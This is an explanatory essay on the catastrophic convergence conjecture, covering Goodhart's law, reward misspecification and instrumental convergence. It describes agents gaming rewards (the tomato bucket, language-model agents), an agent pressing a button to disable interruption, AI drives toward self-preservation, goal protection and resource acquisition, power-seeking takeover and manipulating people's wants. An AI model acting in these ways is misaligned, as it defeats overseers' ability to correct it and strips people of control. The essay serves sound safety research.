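# The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture: Do Most Misspecified Goals Lead to the Same Dangers?

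## Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

In 2020, the researcher Alex Turner proposed the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It is the claim that when an AI's goals differ from what people want, pursuing them well tends to end in catastrophe because it involves gaining power. The conjecture draws on two older ideas. Goodhart's law, from economics, is about what happens to a measure once somebody optimises it. Instrumental convergence, from the philosophy of AI, is about the means shared by agents with very different goals. Both are easiest to state in a simple model of decision-making, in which a goal is a rule for awarding points.

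### A small decision problem

A cleaning robot stands in the hallway of a house where 5 litres of water have spilled on the kitchen floor and 8 litres in the bathroom upstairs. Its battery allows one mopping job, and the day ends when that job is done. From the hallway the robot can mop the kitchen or climb to the landing. From the landing it can mop the bathroom or go back down.

The hallway, the landing and the end of the day are the *states* of this problem, and the moves are its *actions*. A *reward function* represents the goal by assigning a number to each state or outcome. Here it gives one point for each litre of spilled water the robot removes. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In this problem, each policy specifies one move for the hallway and one for the landing, so there are four policies. Under two of them, the robot starts with the kitchen and earns 5 points. Under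 the third, it climbs the stairs and mops the bathroom, earning 8 points. Under the last, it goes up and down the stairs forever and earns nothing.

Most models also *discount* the future: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma). A policy that earns R₀ at the first step, R₁ at the second and so on is then worth

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The kitchen gives a reward of 5 immediately, while the bathroom gives a reward of 8 one step later, which is worth 8γ now. If γ is 0.9, the bathroom is worth 7.2 and taking the stairs is better, but if γ is 0.5, it is worth only 4 and the kitchen is better. The two are worth the same at γ = 0.625, so the best behaviour depends on how heavily the future is weighted as well as on the goal.

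Now suppose the bathroom is locked on half of all days, and the robot can find this out only on the landing. With γ = 0.9, climbing has a 50% chance of yielding 7.2. If the bathroom is locked, the robot can still go back and mop the kitchen two steps late, for 5 × 0.81 = 4.05. The *expected* reward, which is the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is about 5.6, so climbing is still better than going straight to the kitchen.

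An *optimal policy* is one that earns the highest expected reward available. It is a property of the problem, so it exists whether or not training ever finds it. Textbooks call this kind of problem a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used this form for a set of small test worlds built at the AI company DeepMind. The value its agents placed on a reward was multiplied by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counted for a little over a third of its full value.

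### True reward and proxy reward

So far the robot's reward function has matched what the owner of the house wants. But in practice the robot may be unable to tell spilled water from other water. Suppose it has only a gauge on its tank, and the designers award one point for each litre that enters the tank. This measurable stand-in, which the robot optimises, is called the *proxy reward*, while the *true reward* is what the designers want. The two rewards are exactly equal for all four policies, so testing those policies would not reveal a fault.

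Then the robot gains one more action. On the landing, it can run a hose from a tap and take in 20 litres. With γ = 0.9, this is worth 18 points of proxy reward, more than any real cleaning job, but it earns no true reward because both spills stay where they are. *Misspecification* is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. Here the difference existed before the tap was available, but it did no harm until the robot had an action that could exploit it.

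Designers accept this risk because they seldom have an alternative. A learning algorithm must receive a number after every step, but what people want does not come in that form. According to Leike and colleagues, the true reward in real applications is only implicit in the behaviour the designer hopes to see, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it as a function. They consider it nearly impossible to write an error-free reward function for any reasonably complex real-world task.

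### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The worry for AI is that optimisation magnifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want (*Embedded Agency*, 2019).

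Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind the collapse, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because selecting the highest score also selects for luck. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points above average in the quality that matters. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency*, will have this problem. The effect occurs with every imperfect proxy, but it is mild in this model because a higher score still means a better expected result, though the improvement is smaller than the score suggests.

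*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relationship between a proxy and the goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design limit, so a rule linking its readings to storm damage works in ordinary weather but fails in the strongest winds. This variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship changes sharply at a point that nobody has yet observed.

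*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an action changes the measure but not the thing it is meant to measure. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises the metric without adding to what they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a possible version for language models. Developers often train these against a *reward model*, a network that approximates people's preferences among answers. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may give higher scores to length itself, and optimisation then produces longer answers that are no better.

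In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second agent with its own goals breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the usual story, which Manheim and Garrabrant tell with some doubt about its history, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to kill them. The altered grades would also belong here if the teacher were working to someone else's target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not measure this variant because, it says, the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies. It warns that its results might not hold for systems strong enough to use them.

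El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, that is, on how often the measure differs greatly from the goal. If very large errors are common enough, hard optimisation can select for the error at the expense of the goal.

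### Tomatoes that look watered

*Reward hacking* is scoring well on the proxy reward in a way the designers did not want. Leike and colleagues, who call it "reward gaming", built a very simple example. Their gridworlds are boards of at most ten by ten cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each board has a visible reward function, which the agent optimises, and a hidden performance function, which measures how well the agent does what the designers want. These correspond to the proxy reward and the true reward.

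On the tomato board, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and at every step each plant has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. In one cell, the agent has a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered, whatever its real condition. Staying there earns the maximum proxy reward while the tomatoes dry out. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and discarded the worst-performing quarter. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

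In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this is a cobra effect. The designers tied the agent's goal to a metric, and the agent changed a cause of the metric that the designers had not considered.

The agent had not malfunctioned. Leike and colleagues concede that the test can look unfair, since the agent has no obvious way to distinguish between a bucket that hides dry plants and a clever sprinkler that waters all of them. They chose it because reward functions will contain errors, so designers need agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They also note that an agent that performs poorly in unfamiliar surroundings loses reward and so has an incentive to become more robust, whereas a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault.

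Language models show a similar gap in the same tomato gridworld, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the raw scores. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the gridworlds to four models from 2025, without training them on the task. In the tomato gridworld, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in proxy reward and 3.41 in true reward. Two other models also scored higher on proxy reward, but by smaller margins, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The highest possible proxy reward was about 55, so none of the four came close to fully exploiting it.

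The prompts also left out the goal. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating it only on a different board, where the agent should steer a boat round a track. Stating the goal there raised the true reward of Qwen3-235B-Instruct from −9.06 to 21.96, out of a maximum of about 45. Some of the gap on the tomato board may therefore arise because the prompts didn't tell the models what to do.

The failure is harmless because the agent needs nothing from outside the bucket cell, nobody obstructs it, and the board resets after at most 100 steps. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) treats an "extinction-level" Goodhart's law as a separate question, and notes that earlier papers on the ordinary law do not try to identify which models would be informative about the extinction-level version. A wrong goal would lead to catastrophe only if there were some reason for the agent to interfere with people.

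### Means that many goals share

Another of the gridworlds contains a simple example of such a reason. The agent has to pass through a corridor to reach its goal cell, and half the time an interruption there freezes it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. The reward function only gives 50 points for reaching the goal cell and subtracts 1 point per step. The highest-scoring policy still presses the button, and A2C learned to press it. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions because of the way it updates its estimates.

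The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) had made the general argument a decade earlier in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving themselves, protecting their goals from modification, protecting themselves from harm, and acquiring resources. He later illustrated the case for self-protection with a chess robot, whose goal of playing good chess gives it a reason to stay on because it can't play when it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) makes a parallel case for acquiring resources, since most goals require them and having more usually allows a better outcome.

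One item on the list is Omohundro's expectation that almost all systems will protect the instruments by which they measure success. The tomato agent fits this even though it spoils its own view. Its reward function counts plants that look watered, and the bucket makes every plant look watered, so if the agent protected anything, it would be the bucket.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name *instrumental convergence*. An instrumental value is something worth having as a means. His thesis is that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five:

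- Self-preservation: an agent that still exists later can act for its goal later, even if it places no value on survival as such.
- Goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to serve its present goals in future if it still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning and better information lead to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of whatever the goal calls for.
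- Resource acquisition: matter, energy, space and time are of use in almost any project. Even an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could spend further resources on checking the count again and again, provided that checking had no relevant cost.

Bostrom qualifies most of these convergent instrumental goals. An agent may change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence. One that lacks cheap technology, or faces equally strong rivals, may find expansion not worthwhile. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people in modern societies pursue many different goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

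A companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, greater intelligence does not by itself fix a bad goal. Bostrom combines the two claims in the example of a superintelligent system whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In many situations it would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more decimals, then destroy them once their destruction would produce more. A tomato agent with comparable abilities would have the same kind of reason to keep everyone away from its bucket.

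The support for all this is worked cases and informal argument. "A wide range" of goals could mean most goals or a small minority, and an agent with a reason to gain resources may have a stronger reason not to. Turner's conjecture is a claim about proportions, since it concerns what unaligned goals tend to lead to. Testing it requires a definition of power exact enough to calculate with.

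## What the conjecture claims

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, published the conjecture on the discussion forum LessWrong on 14 February 2020, in a post titled *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. The post was part of a series about limiting an AI's unwanted effects on the world when nobody can list everything it should avoid. The full conjecture is: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

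He argued for it informally, without a proof, and gave it a 70% chance of being true when he finished the series. He also quoted earlier work by two AI researchers. Paul Christiano had written that catastrophes would mostly come from AI systems failing to pursue convergent instrumental goals on people's behalf. Jessica Taylor had argued that people's share of the resources in space will roughly match their share of power when settlement begins, unless a disaster prevents any agent from settling space. Taylor considered keeping the balance of power in people's favour to be most of the alignment problem.

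### Attainable utility and catastrophe

*Attainable utility* is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its current state if it tried. For a reward function R and a state s, Turner equates it with the optimal value V*_R(s), the highest expected reward any policy can earn from that state. With γ = 0.9 and the bathroom unlocked, the cleaning robot in the hallway has an attainable utility of 7.2 for mopping. If somebody locks the bathroom permanently, this falls to 5, and if somebody takes the mop away, it falls to 0. These drops occur even if the robot was not going to clean anything. Other goals have their own attainable utilities in the same state. For example, if a goal gives one point for reaching the landing, the robot can still earn that point without a mop.

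A catastrophe for an agent, in Turner's sense, is an event that destroys its ability to get what it wants. An *objective catastrophe* does this to many agents with different goals. An asteroid strike on Earth is one, because people, trout and AI systems could no longer survive there or do most other things. The agents do not have to be present. Smashing a fish tank with no fish in it still destroys a fish's ability to live there. Other catastrophes affect only agents with one particular goal. Turner's example is an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so one tied shoe is a catastrophe for it.

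Turner thinks that most catastrophes for people are objective. If so, a designer could describe them without fully listing human values, because people would be losing things like energy, time and survival. An AI takeover fits the definition less neatly than an asteroid strike does, because the AI's own abilities grow while everyone else's shrink. Charlie Steiner commented on Turner's post that an agent could avoid objective catastrophes and still have an incentive to take power from humans. Turner replied that he found the concept useful but was not proposing "avoid objective catastrophes" as a goal for an AI.

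As defined, attainable utility can be high for a person whom nobody would call powerful. In a short talk in June 2020, Turner imagined someone facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate all the soldiers watching, and an optimal policy would begin with it. The victim's attainable utility would then be high for almost any goal. Turner preferred to ask how well a learning algorithm of about human ability could pursue the goal from there. When Ben Pace asked how to tell which plans such an algorithm could find, Turner suggested limiting its data or search time, but said he had no clean answer yet. The conjecture needs some limit of this kind because, without one, even a takeover might not count as a catastrophe, since there could always be some undiscovered action that would reverse it.

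### Which goals and which worlds

Turner defines an aligned goal using a stricter kind of optimality. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal and remains optimal as γ rises towards 1, which represents the agent caring more about the future. A reward function is aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want, and unaligned otherwise.

Before the hose was available, only the robot's bathroom policy was Blackwell-optimal, since it was the best policy at every γ above 0.625. With the hose, filling the tank from the tap is the best policy under the proxy reward at every γ above 0.25. That policy is therefore Blackwell-optimal, but it cleans nothing, so the proxy reward is unaligned.

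The word "all" makes the test demanding. A reward function that gives zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including catastrophic ones. It therefore counts as unaligned, although it gives the agent no reason to choose a catastrophic policy over any other. The conjecture is more interesting for goals that favour a catastrophic policy over harmless ones, and Turner seems to have had these in mind when he wrote of "power-seeking incentives".

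Turner doubts that every class of reward functions contains an aligned one. For example, if the only available goals are weighted sums of a webcam's pixel values, probably none of them is aligned. But he withdrew an earlier remark that an AI's goal is "almost never" aligned with people's. He noted that in a world with finitely many states and actions, a goal drawn uniformly at random has a nonzero chance of making a human-aligned policy optimal. The correction does not give the size of that chance, which could be tiny.

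The conjecture is about optimal policies, and whether trained systems come close to them is a separate question. Turner later rejected the idea that a reward function specifies a trained agent's goal. He restricts the conjecture to the real world and other sufficiently complex environments with several agents, so he does not count the harmless optimal policy for noughts and crosses as a counterexample. The restriction is reasonable, but the post gives no threshold for "sufficiently complex", so optimal policies in toy worlds provide only weak evidence for or against the conjecture.

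A change of wording also affects the conjecture's scope. The first version of the post was about *outer alignment*, which concerns whether designers specify the right objective, while *inner alignment* concerns whether the trained system adopts that objective. Turner later called the original wording a mistake and said he had meant *impact alignment*, which concerns how an AI's behaviour affects people, rather than *intent alignment*, which concerns whether the AI is trying to help. The new wording allows for catastrophes from goals that a system acquired by accident in training. However, the definition of an aligned reward function still refers to optimal policies, so the conjecture does not cover a system that pursues no goal well.

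### The frequency claim and the causal claim

Because of the words "tend to" and "because of", the conjecture can be read as two different claims. Joe Collman, in a comment on Turner's post, compared it with the sentence "people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen", which implies that most such people die. Read the same way, the conjecture implies the *frequency claim*, that most unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies.

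Collman understood Turner to mean instead that when a non-evil goal has a catastrophic optimal policy, power-seeking is the reason. Collman proposed this as the official wording. This is the *causal claim*, and it applies only to the goals that do lead to catastrophe, however few they are.

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unaligned goals have catastrophic optimal policies, and power-seeking is the cause in 9 of those cases. Then the causal claim is true, but the frequency claim is false. If instead 900 of the goals have catastrophic optimal policies, but 800 of those policies cause catastrophe without gaining power, the frequency claim is true and the causal claim is false.

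Collman's comparison also shows a gap in the published wording. The sentence about the moon doesn't imply that people would tend to survive there if they had oxygen, because the moon can kill them in other ways. Similarly, an agent whose goal leads to catastrophe through power-seeking might still cause one after designers removed the incentive to seek power. Turner needs the stronger claim that removing this incentive would tend to prevent catastrophe, because his proposed safeguard, attainable utility preservation, relies on penalising an agent for gaining power. Collman worried that readers would accept a weak reading of the conjecture and then draw conclusions that only a strong reading supports.

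In the post, Turner defends the causal claim. He says "tend to" means that power-seeking is realistically the reason to worry about catastrophe, since agents otherwise seem to have little incentive to harm people badly. He suggests that the conjecture may explain adversarial Goodhart in this setting, because an AI that gains by taking control from people becomes their opponent even if it has no interest in them.

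His argument consists of two sub-claims:

- As long as people still have control over the future, humanity's long-term attainable utility is still reasonably high.
- Realistically, agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals. Turner is "fairly sure" of this one.

If the first sub-claim is true, a catastrophe can happen only where people have lost control, and if the second is true, any incentive an agent had to take that control was an incentive to gain power. Together they support the causal claim. The frequency claim needs separate support because the sub-claims do not establish how many unaligned goals give an agent a reason to take control.

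Turner names several cases that fall outside the conjecture:

- A goal for which inaction is the only optimal policy is unaligned but not catastrophic. Another commenter, Pattern, replied that this depends on the job, since giving such a goal to an asteroid-defence system at a critical time could itself be a catastrophic act.
- An "evil" goal that values harming people has a catastrophic optimal policy, but the harm is what the agent wants, so power-seeking does not explain it.
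- An AI that mismanages the power grid could trigger a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture concerns the pressures that make catastrophic policies optimal, and a blunder of this kind is not optimal.
- Many parties might deploy similar agents whose combined effects are dangerous. Turner considers only a single capable AI and leaves this "structural risk" aside.

The exception for accidents most limits the conjecture's practical value. If AI systems are more likely to cause a disaster by mistake than by pursuing a goal too well, the causal claim could be true of optimal policies and still explain few actual disasters.

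Turner has also made the frequency claim outside the post. In the June 2020 talk, he gave the conjecture in its causal form and then asked why unaligned goal maximisers "tend to cause catastrophes", assuming that they do. In September 2021, he told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that only "a very small set of objective functions" would lead an AI that maximises over outcomes to choose a non-catastrophic one.

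Whether a claim holds for most goals also depends on how the goals are weighted. After the talk, a questioner with the username habryka told Turner that his results seemed to hold only for a particular weighting. If goals were sampled mainly from strange ones that favour being unable to do things, habryka said, agents would care about shutting themselves off and would not seek power. Turner answered that in a system with finitely many states one can weight all possible rewards equally, and that doing so recovers the ordinary notion of power. This gives "most goals" a definite meaning, but designers do not choose goals uniformly at random.

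### Same means, same loss, same final state

"Convergence" can mean that agents with different goals use the same means, that they cause people the same loss, or that they bring about the same final state of the world. Bostrom and Tarsney (2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*) both use "instrumental convergence" in the first sense.

Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. Both can use steel, electricity and factories, and both do better if nobody switches them off. If either takes over the world, people lose most of their ability to get what they want, whether the world ends up full of paperclips or full of staples. A world full of paperclips would also be a catastrophe for the staple maximiser.

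According to the conjecture, misspecified goals tend to lead to the same loss for people because agents pursue them by the same means, which is gaining power. This can be true even if different goals would produce very different worlds. A stronger objection is that agents can use the same means without harming anyone. Two charities with different aims both raise money, usually without serious harm to anyone. The conjecture therefore also depends on the claim that a capable agent gains power at people's expense. Turner supports this claim with a thought experiment about two power-seekers, Ogre and Giant, who cannot both be king.

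The shared loss is a loss of ability, and outcomes that involve it can differ greatly in how bad they are. Andrew Jacob Sauer objected in a comment that even an asteroid strike prevents torture, whereas an AI with an evil goal would be bad for people by every measure. Calling both a catastrophe hides this difference. He thought releasing a paperclip maximiser would be the best option if the alternative was probably an evil AI. Turner agreed with that choice and said he had never meant a catastrophe to be the worst possible outcome.

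Sauer also suspected that Turner's "catastrophe" meant the loss of human control, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner disagreed, arguing that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want does not destroy their ability to get it. On this view, keeping control is sufficient but not necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

### Losses that leave people in control

Turner's first sub-claim is that people who keep control also keep a reasonably high attainable utility. This seems to conflict with a familiar argument in AI safety that human values are complicated and fragile. A mind that had nearly all of them but lacked boredom, for example, might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. Turner replies that people's *ability* to achieve what they value is less fragile than the list of values. With energy, time, workers and competence, people can build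 a better future. An AI that optimises a list with one item missing may produce a terrible world, but people who notice the missing item can restore it if they still have control.

He gives several reasons for thinking this ability is robust. Much of what people care about seems to add up roughly over space and time, so a bad event in one place does not stop them from improving things in another. People also have many sources of value, and they often care more about what the universe is like than about its exact history. If their values were more delicate, learning that a particular event had once happened would partly ruin the universe for them forever, which he finds unrealistic.

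Kaj Sotala, another commenter, suggested that some values may be ways of protecting attainable utility. Boredom, for example, keeps people from repeating one experience while they lose their ability to avoid disasters. Turner thought it plausible that some values evolved because they help maintain people's ability to get what they want. If so, Turner's sub-claim would be easier to believe, but neither offered evidence for the idea beyond its plausibility.

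Martín Soto questioned the point about history. He wrote that many people believe events like the Holocaust make the universe worse forever, and that the loss may be so large that later good could hardly outweigh it. Attainable utility does not include such a loss, since it measures only what an agent can still achieve. This is also a problem for future events. If an AI caused a plague that killed half of humanity, and the survivors stayed in control and recovered, humanity's long-term attainable utility could still be reasonably high. The plague would be a catastrophe for each victim, but perhaps not for humanity in Turner's sense. The definition makes the sub-claim easier to defend by excluding disasters that most people would want it to include.

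Whether losing one irreplaceable good is catastrophic depends on how the values of different goods combine. Suppose ten goods, one of them a language with its whole literature, contribute 10 points each to a total of 100. If the language disappears forever, the loss is sad but not catastrophic, because the values add up and 90 points are still attainable. If the values were multiplied instead, losing any one good would leave nothing. Turner claims only that much of human value is roughly additive, so the sub-claim could fail for any good on which the others depend.

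The ability to enjoy anything may be such a good. Turner considers a traumatic event that leaves people unable to get what they want but does not affect AI systems or trout. He does not accept it as a counterexample, because the traumatised people would also be worse at surviving or building red cubes, so they would have lost power in general. But a narrower injury could remove enjoyment and leave people's other abilities intact. They could still build red cubes, vote and run power stations, but much of what they value would be out of reach. Turner's answer would still work if they could use their remaining power to repair the injury. If the injury were irreversible, they would have lost a great deal despite keeping control.

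Lasting manipulation is the hardest case for the sub-claim, because attainable utility may not fall at all. Suppose an AI permanently persuades nearly everyone to want whatever suits it. People still have the money, the votes and the off switch. Their attainable utility is high by their old values, since they could still build the future they once wanted if they tried, and also by their new values, since they are getting what they want. Turner's method for the soldiers does not help, because it also measures how well a person could pursue a given goal.

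One solution is to say that manipulated people are not in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as requiring an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". They formally define a variant called shutdown instructability and prove that it preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. If "control" includes freedom from inappropriate influence, manipulation no longer contradicts Turner's first sub-claim.

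This makes the second sub-claim harder to defend, because manipulation now counts as taking control, and Turner must say that agents manipulate people only to gain power. A system whose goal is to win people's approval might change what they want simply because that is the easiest way to win it. The manipulation would achieve the goal directly, without the system having to gain power for later use. So the first sub-claim is plausible for people who can still judge for themselves and repair what goes wrong, but that reading of "control" leaves manipulation as a possible exception to the causal claim.

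### The argument in numbered premises

Turner's sub-claims support only the causal claim. A full argument that misspecified goals are likely to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking also has to cover the frequency claim and its application to real systems. It has six premises:

1. The objectives that designers give to AI systems differ from what people want, and even a small difference can cost a great deal when a capable agent optimises the objective.
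2. In a complex world with other agents, the optimal policies for most unaligned goals involve gaining power.
3. When a sufficiently capable agent gains power in this way, it does so at people's expense, to the point of destroying their ability to get what they want.
4. As long as people keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
5. Apart from rare goals that value harm, agents have a reason to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.
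6. The AI systems that people actually train pursue goals well enough for conclusions about optimal policies to apply to them.

Premises 2 and 3 give the frequency claim, while premises 4 and 5 support the causal claim. If most goals gave no reason to gain power, the frequency claim would fail, but power-seeking might still explain most of the catastrophes that do occur. Premises 1 and 6 turn a claim about possible goals into a prediction about AI systems. Without premise 1, designers might reliably choose goals from the safe minority. Without premise 6, the behaviour of optimal policies would be a poor guide to what a trained system will do.

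## When a slightly wrong objective causes a large loss

The cleaning robot's proxy reward failed because tap water could inflate it. A proxy can also fail by leaving out things people value, even if everything it counts is valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions and works out when they lead to unlimited losses. Its result is the clearest support for the premise that a small error in an objective can cause a large loss, though it depends on how much worse the omitted things can get.

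### A proxy that leaves something out

In the model, the world has several attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. The proxy reward depends on only some of them. All the attributes share one limit, so an agent that has reached it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The agent starts in some state and keeps changing the world until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

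Suppose a system manages a reservoir that can release up to 10 units of water a day. It sends x units to farms and y units to a river. The true value is √x + √y, so each extra unit sent to either place adds less value than the one before, but the proxy reward is only √x. At the start, the farms and the river each receive 4 units a day, and 2 units go unused.

| Farms (x) | River (y) | Proxy reward | True value |
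|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

If the system begins by giving the unused water to the farms, true value rises almost to its maximum of 4.47, which requires 5 units each for the farms and the river. The system then starts taking water from the river. The last unit it takes adds 0.16 to the proxy reward but lowers the river's contribution to true value by 1. Over the whole run, the proxy reward rises from 2 to 3.16 while true value falls from 4 to 3.16, a loss of about a fifth. An inspector who visited during the run, before the farms received 9 units, would have found true value higher than at the start.

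The empty river is an example of a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy reward rises with every attribute it includes and the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If the river still had some water, the agent could increase the proxy reward by moving a little of it to the farms, so it would not have settled yet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state "may not even be suboptimal". If the true value were x + y/10, for example, sending all the water to the farms would be the best policy.

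The starting point matters too. If the farms and the river had begun with 1 unit each, true value would have risen from 2 to 3.16. The final state would be the same, and just as far below the optimum, but people would be better off than before. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theoretical work on misspecification often misses this distinction because it measures losses from the optimum. They propose comparing an agent's performance with the *baseline value*, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below that level is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also performs below it.

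### When the loss has no limit

Taking water from the river can lower true value only so far in this example, because √y never falls below zero. If true value is instead ln x + ln y, using natural logarithms, and the proxy reward is ln x, the loss has no limit. True value starts at 2.77. It falls to about −0.01 when the river receives 0.1 units and the farms 9.9, to −2.30 when the river receives 0.01 units, and to −4.61 when it receives 0.001. Each further tenfold cut in the river's water lowers true value by about another 2.3 points but raises the proxy reward by less than 0.01. Since ln x + ln y equals the logarithm of x times y, this is a case of goods whose values multiply.

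Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the general conditions. Choose any level of true value, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually take true value below that level if two conditions hold:

- The possible states at or above the chosen level form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
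- At least one unnamed attribute has a low enough minimum.

The first condition is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of guarantee. If it fails at some level, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while true value keeps returning to that level or above.

Diminishing returns make the first condition likely to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra true value it yields per unit of the shared resource it uses. Suppose that true value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that each further unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource. Then the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, because shifting resources from a neglected attribute to a plentiful one gains less and less true value relative to what it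 loses.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content online. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy because these are easier to measure. True value is the sum of all four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a true value of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can be negative, the proxy is highest when these two are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a true value of 14.1. Maximizing the proxy therefore lowers true value if it starts above 14.1. In the simulation, true value first rose and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

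The theorem partly supports the premise about slight errors, because leaving out a single attribute among thousands is enough to cause a large loss. But the loss of that attribute must be able to outweigh gains in all the others, as the loss of breathable air could. Omitting a good that people can live without does limited harm. The error is slight in the number of attributes omitted, though the omitted attribute may be very important.

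The shared limit is also a strong assumption. If the farms and the river had separate water supplies, a system that maximised water for the farms would gain nothing by taking water from the river. The result also requires the agent to optimise one fixed proxy as far as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) says that most reported reward hacking is benign, and that it is unclear whether scenarios such as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid.

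### Errors with heavy tails

The reservoir's proxy omits a known quantity. In other cases, the proxy is the true value plus a varying error, and the damage depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. A bell curve has a light tail. When errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptionally high true value.

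El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated what happens when someone keeps only the highest-scoring options. They assumed that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that errors in the scores are independent of them. If the errors are exponentially distributed, stricter selection raises the expected true value until it levels off. If the errors follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the expected true value rises at first but then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

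The fall occurs because an option with low true value needs a larger error to pass the same threshold. When errors follow a power law, options that need larger errors also tend to exceed the threshold by more. So among the options that pass, the worse ones tend to score higher.

This can begin with modest selection. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The problem disappears if true values have a heavier tail than the errors, because an extreme score then usually reflects an extreme true value.

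*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the same idea to language models. Developers who train a model against a reward model often add a penalty for moving too far from the original, or base, model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from the base model's, in units called nats. Developers hope that staying close to the base model will keep the new model from exploiting the reward model's worst errors.

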